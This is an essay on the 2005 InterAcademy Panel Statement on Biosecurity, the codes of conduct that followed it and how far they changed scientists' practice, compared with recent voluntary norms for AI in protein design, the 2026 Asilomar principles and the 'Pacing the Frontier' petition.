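# The 2005 InterAcademy Panel Statement on Biosecurity as a model for researcher-led AI norms

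## What did the science academies say about biosecurity in 2005, and why?

In the IAP Statement on Biosecurity, a two-page document dated 7 November 2005, several dozen national science academies set out five principles for researchers whose work could help somebody make a biological weapon. An academy of science, such as Britain's Royal Society, is a society of distinguished scientists that also advises governments. The InterAcademy Panel (IAP) is the worldwide network of these academies. It started in 1993, had 93 members in 2005, and is now part of the InterAcademy Partnership, which keeps the initials. The IAP regularly issues statements for its members to endorse, including earlier ones on population, cities and human cloning, but this was its first on weapons.

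The treaty behind the statement is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) puts the membership at 189 states, up from 155 in 2005. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons plant. It can be hard to tell from the outside which of the two a facility is.

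This is one form of the problem known as dual use. *The 2nd International Forum on Biosecurity*, the US National Academies' record of a 2008 conference, defines dual use as the possibility of advances "intended for legitimate and beneficent purposes" being used for malevolent ones. It also contains the fullest history of the statement. Older defence jargon mostly used the term for hardware, such as fast computers and stealth materials, but in biology it also covers knowledge and technique.

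Biosafety means measures against accidents with dangerous organisms, while biosecurity means measures against their theft, deliberate release and misuse, including misuse of knowledge about them. French, German, Russian and Chinese either have no word for biosecurity or use the same word for both, which is awkward for a text meant for the whole world.

### How codes of conduct got onto the agenda

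The BWC has never had inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added on-site checks, but the talks collapsed in the summer of 2001. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that on 25 July the head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, announced that Washington would not support the draft "even with changes". He argued that inspections would put American commercial secrets and biodefence work at risk and have almost no chance of catching violators. At a press conference afterwards, he mentioned alternatives that included "codes of ethics" to remind people that biological weapons are forbidden.

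Mahley had suggested a code before the first of the anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States that autumn, but the letters made the idea more urgent. On 1 November, in the middle of the scare, President Bush (2001), in *Statement on Strengthening the International Regime Against Biological Weapons*, put seven proposals to the treaty's members, including a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists that would have "universal recognition".

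The treaty's five-yearly review conference opened later that month and adjourned on its last day, after the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had been negotiating the protocol. When it resumed a year later, its president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a short programme of annual meetings. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, reports that the United States was widely said to have insisted that the proposal's wording not change at all. Members accepted it on 14 November 2002. The Fifth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002) lists five topics for 2003 to 2005, the last of them "the content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists". Chevrier points out that all five came from a longer list the United States had presented the year before. She expected codes to be simpler than the other four topics.

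The list did not include verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that the treaty still has no formal arrangements for it. The last session of the current talks on strengthening the treaty is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

Some scientists had been working on biosecurity separately. In October 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the MIT biologist Gerald Fink, released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The council had begun planning it before the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters. The committee mostly recommended that scientists govern themselves better, supported by some federal guidelines and an advisory body, and it argued that any serious effort had to be international.

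### Why principles and not a code

According to the National Academies, the IAP's General Assembly received a proposal about a code in December 2003, and the Executive Committee formed the Biosecurity Working Group the following February. This probably explains why the IAP dates the group to a 2003 decision of the Assembly, while the group itself, in a statement issued through the IAP (2016), gave 2004. Italy's Accademia dei Lincei led the group at first, with the academies of China, Cuba, Nigeria and the United States. The Royal Society joined in September 2004, and the Dutch academy took over as chair later that year.

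Koos van der Bruggen (2009), in *Science of Mass Destruction*, credits the Fink report with inspiring the group. He also writes that the IAP first considered a code of conduct for its own members. The group dropped this idea fairly quickly. According to the National Academies, it reasoned that codes work best when the people they cover feel some ownership, and that people feel more ownership towards a local or national body than a global one. So the IAP would write principles for others to turn into codes.

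That argument is plausible, but it was also convenient, because an academy could endorse a set of principles without taking on any duty to enforce them. The IAP's procedures were also slow. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, which the UN had asked to help with a code, wanted to write one jointly with the IAP and finish it by June 2005. By autumn 2004 it was clear that the IAP could not draft a text and collect endorsements in time, and the two efforts continued separately.

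The draft got its main outside review in March 2005 at a forum in Como, Italy, that the IAP ran with three other scientific bodies. Just over 50 people from 20 countries attended. A small group on codes of conduct went through the text, and the drafters revised it in response, but the forum's rules barred formal conclusions.

In June the BWC's members held their own expert meeting in Geneva, under the British ambassador John Freeman. Freeman (2005) explained in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts* that he admitted outsiders as "Guests of the Meeting" because governments did not necessarily have the expertise. Delegates from 82 states and 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry organisations attended, and the foreign secretary of the Cuban academy presented the IAP draft. Freeman made clear that nobody expected the states to devise or adopt a code that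 year.

The IAP released the final text on 1 December, four days before the treaty's political meeting, and Freeman circulated it to every delegation. The states put several of the IAP's principles into an annex to their report, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*. They also trimmed Freeman's own recommendations and left codes of conduct voluntary.

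### The five principles

In the preamble, the IAP (2005) offered the principles to scientists who "may wish to define a code of conduct" and added that the list was not comprehensive. The usual verb is "should", and "must" and "shall" never appear.

The first principle, awareness, applies to every scientist at all times. It opens with the firmest words in the document, that scientists have "an obligation to do no harm". To meet it, they should consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, accept that a clear conscience does not excuse ignoring how others might misuse it, and refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind".

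In *Do no harm, 1* (2024), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, calls doing no harm an incredibly low bar. He prefers the line about conscience because it means that responsibility does not stop at publication.

The refusal clause is the only place where the academies told scientists not to do a particular kind of research, and it rules out almost nothing, because dual-use research by definition has a good use as well as a bad one. For example, virologists made bird flu strains that could pass between mammals, in experiments that became notorious in late 2011. Wain-Hobson thinks such work makes the world more dangerous, but its defenders could point to better surveillance and vaccines. One real benefit, however small, is enough to exempt an experiment, because the clause doesn't require anyone to weigh the benefit against the harm. The clause therefore covers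 only research with no use except hurting people, and the BWC already bans such research when it involves germs or toxins.

The second principle, safety and security, is narrower. Scientists who work with agents such as pathogens and toxins "have a responsibility" to use good, safe and secure laboratory procedures. The academies took the standard for these procedures from law, common practice or, in a footnote, the World Health Organization's laboratory manual (IAP, 2005). The principle doesn't seem to cover a researcher who works out dangerous genetic sequences on a computer and never handles a culture.

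Under the principle of education and information, every scientist should know the laws, regulations and policies against the misuse of biology, and share and teach them. This principle may have required the most work of the five, though it sounds the mildest, since the National Academies admitted that very few life scientists had any reason to know the details of the BWC or their responsibilities under it.

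The accountability principle covers whistleblowing. It applies when someone becomes aware of activities that "violate" the BWC or international customary law, but the academies gave no test of their own for what counts as a violation. Read literally, this condition is hard to meet. Whether a culture breaches the treaty depends on its purpose, so a laboratory worker has to judge a colleague's purpose before the duty applies. Suspicion alone is not enough, though the later Dutch code covers it. A reckless experiment with a peaceful aim would normally breach neither the treaty nor customary law. The treaty also binds states, which must pass their own laws to reach individuals, so it is unclear whether a lone poisoner "violates" it.

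A scientist who meets these conditions should "raise their concerns" with "appropriate people, authorities and agencies", which the statement does not name. The mention of customary law extends the statement to countries that have not joined the BWC. These include Israel, which has never signed it, and Egypt, which has never ratified it. The academies of both countries endorsed the statement.

The last principle, oversight, applies to scientists who supervise research or evaluate projects and publications. Wain-Hobson likes its broad scope, which includes administrators, review bodies and journal editors. They have to "promote adherence" to the other principles and act as role models. It does not require them to screen proposals for risk or to stop any.

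The statement includes no penalty for ignoring its principles and no body to receive reports or check compliance. It has no rules on publication, although a group of leading journal editors had agreed in January 2003 that some papers were too dangerous to print, and the Como forum had devoted a session to the question. It also sets no date for its own revision. The treaty's members, meeting days after its release, wanted codes "evaluated for effectiveness, and revised as necessary", as UN Geneva (2005) reported. Some of this is by design. If the statement is raw material for codes, the codes can set the penalties, but only if somebody writes them.

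### Who endorsed it

The usual figure, given by both the National Academies and van der Bruggen, is that 69 of the 93 member academies endorsed the statement. The list printed under the text has 68 names. A New Zealand press release, Scoop's *International Scientists Call To Do No Harm* (2005), gives "over 60" in one paragraph and 68 in another.

Late signatures explain most of the confusion over how many academies signed. One more signature would account for the difference between 68 and 69. Van der Bruggen reports that two more academies signed after members received a reminder, sent with a survey whose results date from January 2008. The IAP (2005) web page lists four academies that later asked to be added: those of Chile and Uzbekistan, the Pontifical Academy and the Caribbean academy.

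The range of academies that signed is more interesting than their number. The American, Chinese and Cuban academies signed, and so did the Russian one, whose government had admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of the BWC. Academies from India and Pakistan also signed, as did those from Israel and Palestine, and from Beijing and Taipei. Getting them all to sign the same statement about weapons was a real achievement, even if it was easier because the statement demanded so little.

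### Who took the initiative

Van der Bruggen doubts that scientists led any of this. He thinks it was "the political and security communities who took the initiative" to involve scientists. He contrasts this with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists held back some of their own gene-splicing experiments because they could not yet guarantee the work was safe.

The dates mostly support his account. An American diplomat brought up codes of conduct in July 2001, a president proposed one that November, and the treaty's members scheduled the topic a year later, all before the IAP had a working group. The best evidence against his account is the Fink report, which was being planned before the attacks, and the journal editors' agreement. Both show that some scientists were already worried, though in the first case they were mainly American. But unlike either of these, the treaty's calendar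 explains why a worldwide network of academies produced a text about codes of conduct in 2005.

The academies worked within that calendar but chose the wording themselves. No diplomats negotiated it line by line, though several signatory academies, including China's, are state institutions. The United States pushed hardest for codes of conduct, and it suggested them on the same day it rejected inspections. It was therefore asking scientists to provide voluntarily some of the assurance that it had declined to give, or to rely on, under a binding agreement.

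## Did the statement change what scientists do?

According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Biosecurity initiatives 2005-2016*, the Biosecurity Working Group sent every member academy a questionnaire to find out what academies, other scientific bodies and governments had done in response to the statement. It sent another a year later. Van der Bruggen reprints the January 2008 results of this second round, in which 21 of the 94 academies asked replied, 11 of them for the first time.

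The 21 replies were a weak response, given that about three quarters of the members had signed the statement. Academies that had acted on it were presumably keener to reply, so the replies probably make the uptake look better than it was. Van der Bruggen found that even among the academies that replied, the most common step was to put the statement on a website.

A few academies did more. Poland's held a conference on dual use, and Israel's reported that legislation on dangerous agents was in preparation. Albania's listed a conference on genetically modified organisms, which is at most a related subject. Some respondents said that most African countries did not rank the threat highly because they weren't involved in making biological weapons.

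Van der Bruggen writes that only the Netherlands went on to develop a national code of conduct. But in his own appendix, Zimbabwe's academy reported "code of conduct developed", and Senegal's reported a national code in preparation. The entries are too short to show whether the Zimbabwean code was national or whether anybody finished the Senegalese one. Even counting both, 94 academies produced only three codes in a little over two years, though the IAP wrote the statement so that others would turn it into codes.

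### The Dutch code

The Dutch code is the best evidence that the statement led to anything concrete. Van der Bruggen describes it as a follow-up to the statement and to the 2005 treaty meetings. But the Dutch government had also asked the academy for a code.

The academy set up a working group to write the code and a focus group of researchers and policymakers to comment on it. Most of the focus group knew about biosafety but had never dealt with deliberate misuse. They worried that new measures would slow research down, limit what they could publish, add bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange samples with colleagues abroad. The working group assured them that the code would not set new rules and was mainly meant to raise awareness.

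The 2007 code is more demanding than this suggests. Under the code, institutions should screen projects for dual-use problems when researchers apply for money, when reviewers assess the application and while the work is under way. If a problem turns up, they should weigh the expected results against the risks. They should also report any suspicion of misuse and protect whistleblowers. The code includes practical duties that the 2005 statement lacks, such as protecting emails about sensitive work and vetting staff, visitors and the recipients of shipments. It covers funders, companies, publishers and even website administrators as well as scientists.

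The Dutch rules of conduct include a duty to weigh benefits against risks, which fills the biggest gap in the IAP's refusal clause. However, the rules don't require anyone to stop a project if the risks outweigh the benefits.

Other bodies wrote codes too. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) lists eight codes and guidance documents from 2005 to 2015, including the IAP's. Of the other seven, only the Dutch code came from a national science academy. The rest came from bodies such as research funders, government advisers and an international union of microbiologists. Germany's Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes, went furthest, with rules that include giving up legal research if its risks are disproportionate. It's hard to tell how much the IAP influenced any of these codes, since the anthrax letters and the treaty meetings were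 also encouraging bodies to write them.

The IAP itself moved towards education and scientific advice. By 2016 its working group thought it was "perhaps best known in Geneva" for workshops that briefed the treaty's members on new science. Participants at a 2008 forum in Budapest had suggested another IAP statement, on how to oversee dual-use research. Van der Bruggen reports that the group took the idea seriously but lacked the means to act on it.

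### The Tianjin Guidelines

The closest successor to the 2005 statement was a model code of conduct drafted by scholars at Tianjin University. China and Pakistan submitted it to the BWC's review conference in 2016 and followed it up in 2018. The 2016 conference only encouraged the "voluntary development, adoption and promulgation of codes of conduct" (quoted in Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021, *The vital importance of a web of prevention*).

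In January 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the IAP began an intensive effort to turn the model code into a set of general principles. The three kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* says the State Department also supported the American side of the project. About 20 outside experts reviewed drafts at two online workshops that spring. The IAP's coordinator, Peter McGrath, helped write the text. The IAP endorsed it through its committees, whereas in 2005 it had collected endorsements academy by academy.

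China's ambassador sent the finished text to the UN that September. As the annex to Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, sets out, the ten principles cover:

- ethical standards
- laws and norms
- responsible conduct of research
- respect for research participants
- management of the research process
- education and training
- dissemination of findings
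- public engagement
- the role of institutions
- international cooperation

The Guidelines are broader than the 2005 statement, and stronger in some places. They call for scientists to consider biosecurity at every stage of a project and to get regular ethical training. But the ten principles omit two of the statement's more pointed duties, since none tells scientists to refuse any kind of research or to report treaty violations they learn of.

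| | IAP statement, 2005 | Dutch code, 2007 | Tianjin Guidelines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky research | Refuse it if it has only harmful consequences | Screen for dual use and weigh results against risks | Identify and manage risks at all stages |
| Publication | No specific rule | Reduce the risk that papers help misuse | Balance benefits against harm |
| Reporting | Raise concerns about treaty violations | Report any finding or suspicion of misuse | No duty to report |
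| Whistleblowers | No protection | No adverse effects for speaking up | No protection |

The sponsors wanted the BWC's members to endorse the Guidelines at the next review conference, in late 2022. In support, the InterAcademy Partnership cited the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar text for chemists commissioned in 2015 by the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical societies then built that text into their training. The Partnership argued that official backing was one reason for the chemists' success and that biologists needed the same. That may well be right, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation with a budget and inspectors to promote its guidelines, and the BWC has nothing comparable.

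Four years later, the treaty's members were still arguing over one sentence about the Tianjin Guidelines. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair proposed that states "welcome" the Guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". The United States had pushed for endorsement in 2022, but CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) records that by December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed only the Tianjin Guidelines.

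By August 2026 the draft included two sentences on the subject. The first encouraged the use of guidelines and codes in general, and the second "acknowledged" the Tianjin Guidelines. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session on 17 August, the United States offered to accept the first sentence if the second was deleted. Russia wanted to keep the second and delete the first. Iran preferred to "take note". China replied that it had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and could not accept anything weaker. India pointed out that three non-governmental institutions had produced the guidelines outside the treaty, without many of the treaty's members. CBW Events recorded no agreement on the Tianjin sentence in the rest of that week, and the talks go into their final session with very little time left.

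These guidelines are voluntary, and hardly anyone in the discussions objected to their content. The American position seems to have changed with American politics. Academies from rival countries can agree on a text, as they did in 2005 and 2021, but their governments may not support it.

### What working scientists think and do

The most direct evidence on whether the norm reached laboratories by some other route comes from *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025). It reports a January and February 2022 survey of life scientists at a prestigious American research university who worked in laboratories that manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Of the 347 people invited, 183 responded, and 127 remained after excluding those who rushed or failed attention checks.

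To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly assigned most participants to answer questions about one type of risk: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological materials, or the release of information that others could misuse. They asked how often a typical scientist in the participant's field should consider that risk, and how often the participant did. Comparing the two answers measures participants against their own standard rather than the researchers'.

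Most researchers considered these risks less often than they thought a typical scientist should. Among faculty and junior researchers combined, 7 of 25 met that standard for accidents, 8 of 28 for information release, and 2 of 31 for deliberate misuse. Faculty met it more often than the others, although there were only six or seven of them in each group. Among postdocs, students and staff, the most common answer was that they had never or almost never considered misuse or information release in connection with their own laboratory.

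Training followed the same pattern. Some 70% had received formal instruction about accidents, 13% about deliberate misuse and 7% about information release. The IAP's third principle was meant to address this by having scientists teach each other the rules against misuse. More than sixteen years later, at a leading university in a country whose academy helped write the statement, very few had taken even an online course on misuse.

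Most of the scientists Greene and colleagues surveyed accepted that they should consider the risks of their work. When asked whether this was unofficially their responsibility, 71% agreed for accidents, 82% for misuse and 93% for information release, the risk they had the least training in. Only seven participants believed that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. They rated information risks as a mild burden to deal with when designing a study, but the heaviest burden of all when writing it up, when a researcher has a finished result and strong reasons to publish it.

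These numbers are limited because they come from one university, and each of the three main groups had between 33 and 37 people. Most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, and 71 of the 91 who rated their laboratory's potential for harm said it had little or none, so some of them may have been right not to worry much. It is also easy to say in a survey that a typical colleague ought to think about bioweapons every month. Greene and colleagues suspect that the people who ignored the invitation care even less about the subject, in which case scientists there are less concerned overall than the survey suggests.

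An earlier American survey, which the National Research Council ran with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and published in 2009, is less useful for judging what scientists do. Greene and colleagues cite it as an example of work on whether scientists support outside rules and oversight.

After the bird flu controversy of 2012, the Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a code of conduct with the help of the people it would cover. Oeschger and Jenal, who ran the project, held three discussion sessions and a panel with 46 scientists. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, already discussed misuse routinely. Participants from other fields thought that awareness was low, even among biosafety officers and managers. Of the more than 30 institutes represented, only one was said to have its own guidelines for responsible behaviour.

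Oeschger and Jenal then showed them a compilation of existing codes, which drew partly on the IAP statement. Many disliked the restrictive, negative tone. Some wanted a short statement of values, like the Hippocratic oath, while others wanted more specific rules. Many doubted that anyone could enforce a code. The academy gave up on a code and published a brochure.

The participants could have been protecting their own freedom, since most were also sceptical of national regulation. But their complaint about codes is reasonable. A code that applies to every life scientist has to be vague, so it gives a researcher little help with a particular experiment.

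None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2005 statement. Greene and colleagues asked about risks, training and incentives, but not whether respondents had heard of the IAP. Nobody measured attitudes with the same questions before and after the statement, or compared countries whose academies signed it with countries whose academies did not. Awareness might have been even lower without the statement. Still, the Dutch focus group, the Swiss sessions and the American survey span roughly fifteen years, and in all three most scientists were unfamiliar with the problem of misuse. This suggests that the statement did not have a large effect on ordinary laboratories.

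### A test case: the bird flu experiments

Surveys mostly reach scientists whose work isn't very dangerous. The dispute over bird flu strains that could pass between mammals is a harder test of the statement. In 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands each submitted a paper on making such a strain from the H5N1 virus. Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022) give a history of the dispute in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

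Both teams could have followed all five of the IAP's principles and still done the experiments. They would have had to think ahead, use good laboratory procedures and know the law. Neither the refusal clause nor the duty to report violations would have applied to work with a peaceful purpose and a plausible benefit.

The oversight principle most closely matches what happened next. It covers people who evaluate publications, and the editors of *Nature* and *Science* asked a US government advisory board to review the papers before publishing them. But the journal editors' own 2003 agreement is a more likely explanation for that request. In March 2012, after hearing from both scientists, the board recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and Fouchier's after further revision. Both papers were published.

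Fouchier's laboratory was also in the Netherlands, the one country that everyone agrees had a national code. The code called for screening, weighing results against risks, and care over publication. Perhaps somebody at Erasmus did all of this and concluded that the benefits were larger, in which case the code was followed but did not restrain the research. Instead of relying on the code, the Dutch government treated publication of the results as an export that needed a licence, which Fouchier's side attacked as an infringement of academic freedom.

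In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on the experiments and eventually extended it to a year. This is the episode's best example of self-governance working, because no law forced them to stop. But they paused only after a public outcry, and researchers were arguing in print that the work was "urgent" while the pause was still on. In January 2013 they ended it themselves, declaring that the benefits outweighed the risks. Wain-Hobson objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments had made the decision, without funders, governments or international organisations having a say.

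The longer stop came from the US government, which controlled much of the money. In 2013 health officials set seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 research, including that scientists had no safer way to answer the same question. Then, in the summer of 2014, about 75 staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in another federal laboratory. That October the White House suspended funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The suspension lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals replaced it.

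In 2016, during the suspension, the same advisory board concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits do not justify their risks. The IAP's refusal clause left out this weighing of benefits against risks, and in this case a funder could act on the board's conclusion. Shinomiya and colleagues quote the IAP statement as an ethical standard for the period after COVID-19, but not in their account of how the flu research was restrained.

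Government control also had limits. The suspension applied only to US federal funding, so privately funded work and work abroad could continue. Shinomiya and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

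## What comparable norms have AI researchers written?

The clearest documented link between the academies' biosecurity texts and AI is a footnote in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR, which co-hosts talks on military AI between American, Chinese and other experts, put 20 proposals to governments in December 2025. One of them is to involve AI and biotechnology companies in working out future rules, including codes of conduct. In the footnote, INHR describes the Tianjin Guidelines as "a useful example and precedent".

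Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, St Petersburg State University and several American groups. Two of them, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had helped to write the Tianjin Guidelines, so the praise for the guidelines is not entirely independent. INHR does not mention the 2005 statement, and no proposal to use that statement as a model for AI has been found, so any resemblance between it and the AI texts may be coincidental.

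### The protein design commitments

Researchers now use AI to design new proteins for drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes, and the same tools might help someone design a toxin. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on this risk, which led to voluntary commitments in 2024. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) lists 154 signatures by 15 March 2024. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* gives a later total of over 170 signatories, all of them scientists who lead research teams.

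The signers include David Baker, the institute's director, who won a Nobel Prize that year for computational protein design. GeekWire reported that the early signers included no researchers from Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, the best-known AI system for predicting protein structures. Signers commit only themselves, and a signature does not imply an endorsement by the signer's institution, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*.

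The signers promise to refrain from research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies". This is much stronger than the IAP's refusal clause, which covers only research with no use except hurting people. Judging "overall" harm requires weighing harms against benefits, so one small benefit no longer excuses an experiment. The second half of the promise is almost too strong. Taken literally, it would rule out a good deal of protein design, because somebody could misuse almost any powerful design tool. The signers presumably don't read it that way, since they also said the benefits of AI in their field outweigh the risks.

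They also accept a duty to report concerning research practices. This duty applies more readily than the IAP's accountability principle, because a worried colleague doesn't have to decide whether anyone has violated a treaty. The institute's summary does not name anyone to receive the reports, and the 2005 statement had the same gap.

The signers' most concrete promise is to buy DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standards for screening orders for dangerous sequences. A protein design is harmless as a computer file, and to make the protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it. Unlike the 2005 safety principle, this promise covers people who work only on a computer, at the point where a design becomes physical. It would be easy to check from a laboratory's invoices, but the commitments are voluntary and nobody appears to have the job of checking.

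Somebody who wants to make a weapon can buy synthetic nucleic acids from a supplier that doesn't screen. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for making screening, customer checks and order records compulsory across the industry.

A DeepLearning.AI commentary, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, called the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". That seems a little harsh, since the 2005 statement had nothing as specific as the DNA promise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the signers also agreed to review their principles regularly. In January 2025 a follow-up meeting, the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, produced recommended actions for scientists, policymakers and funders.

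### How many biological AI models have safeguards?

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines what developers do in practice. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, about six months after the commitments came out. The researchers searched academic databases, used language models to extract details from the papers, and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. A safeguard could be a filter on harmful outputs, a limit on who can use the model, or the removal of dangerous sequences from its training data.

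Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. The figure is that high largely because 95% of frontier large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, had one. Among all the other models, the share was 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models. Safeguards are standard at the few large companies that build frontier models, but very rare in the field that wrote the commitments, biological AI, where universities build most of the models.

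These numbers don't prove that the signers broke their commitments. Epoch AI did not separate the signers' models from other developers' models, some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, and many of the models may be too harmless to need precautions. A safeguard can also be useless, for example when a developer removes virus data from the training set but releases the model in a form that anyone can retrain.

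But the count does show a weakness in the commitments. The signers favour open research and would limit access only to AI systems that "present identified meaningful and unresolved risks". This exception will rarely apply if developers rarely look for risks, and only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment.

More recent proposals are stricter. idw's *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026), a press release from November, summarises a plan that grew out of a workshop of 20 experts a year earlier. The plan includes graded access to sensitive pathogen data, biosecurity checks when funders assess projects, risk assessments throughout a model's life and more binding rules for providers. These are recommendations in a research paper, and nobody has committed to following them.

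### The 2026 Asilomar Principles

In April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, government, civil society and the AI industry met at Asilomar in California, the site of the biologists' 1975 conference. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the seven resulting principles on 18 June as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The conference's secretariat adopted the principles "on the basis of" the discussions, but the participants did not sign them, so it is hard to know how many agree with every line.

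The principles cover:

- the protection of human survival
- human control over the use of nuclear weapons
- nonproliferation and strategic stability
- the duties of AI developers
- the use of AI to monitor weapons programmes
- international inclusion
- disinformation and attacks on nuclear or biological facilities

The drafters used "must" in the heading of every principle, where the academies had preferred "should". But the subject is usually "AI", "AI systems" or "AI governance", whereas the 2005 statement addressed scientists directly. For example, an AI system "must not" cause the use of a nuclear weapon, but it isn't clear which person has failed if it does.

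Only the fourth principle is mainly about developers. They should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to acquire or use, and support stronger oversight as risks grow. This matches the IAP's awareness principle reasonably well, but it is aimed at companies instead of individuals. Berke and colleagues include no duty to refuse or report a project, and they name no body to check whether developers comply.

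The biologists who met at the same location in 1975 restricted their own experiments, while the 2026 principles mostly set conditions for governments, armed forces and companies. The secretariat describes the principles as the first statement of a continuing process, so later versions may be more specific.

### Pacing the Frontier

The text with the most support from people who build frontier AI is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of a few sentences published on 28 July 2026. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

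A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list of signers that day. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but also recruiters and salespeople, so this is a statement by employees, not only researchers.

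The signers are still a small minority of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that they make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Signing the petition doesn't commit anyone to do anything. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers also don't ask any company to slow down now. On the first day, 267 signers were anonymous. Anonymity would be a serious flaw in a code of conduct, because nobody can hold an anonymous person to a promise, but it matters much less in a petition.

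People with very different views could therefore sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google researcher who thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the text understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but thought the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing important signatures. The academies' 2005 statement was a similar compromise between strong wording and broad support.

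It is also unclear how far employees led the effort. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Van der Bruggen's doubts about who really took the initiative in 2005 would apply here too, with companies in place of governments.

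This is a different kind of text from the 2005 statement. In 2001 the US government rejected inspections and suggested that scientists write codes of ethics, whereas in 2026 people working on AI asked the government to help build the means of control. They said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

The signers could also have made promises of their own alongside the request. These employees are best placed to refuse or report dangerous work, but the statement doesn't address either. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

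An earlier letter also asked others to act, but it asked for much more. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, endorsed the letter's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### What AI conferences require

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference organisers have some of the power that the IAP's oversight principle assigns to journal editors and reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, has a code of ethics for its authors, reviewers and organisers. Under the code, NeurIPS expects researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct first. It also expects authors who expose a security flaw in somebody's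 system to follow the owner's disclosure procedures.

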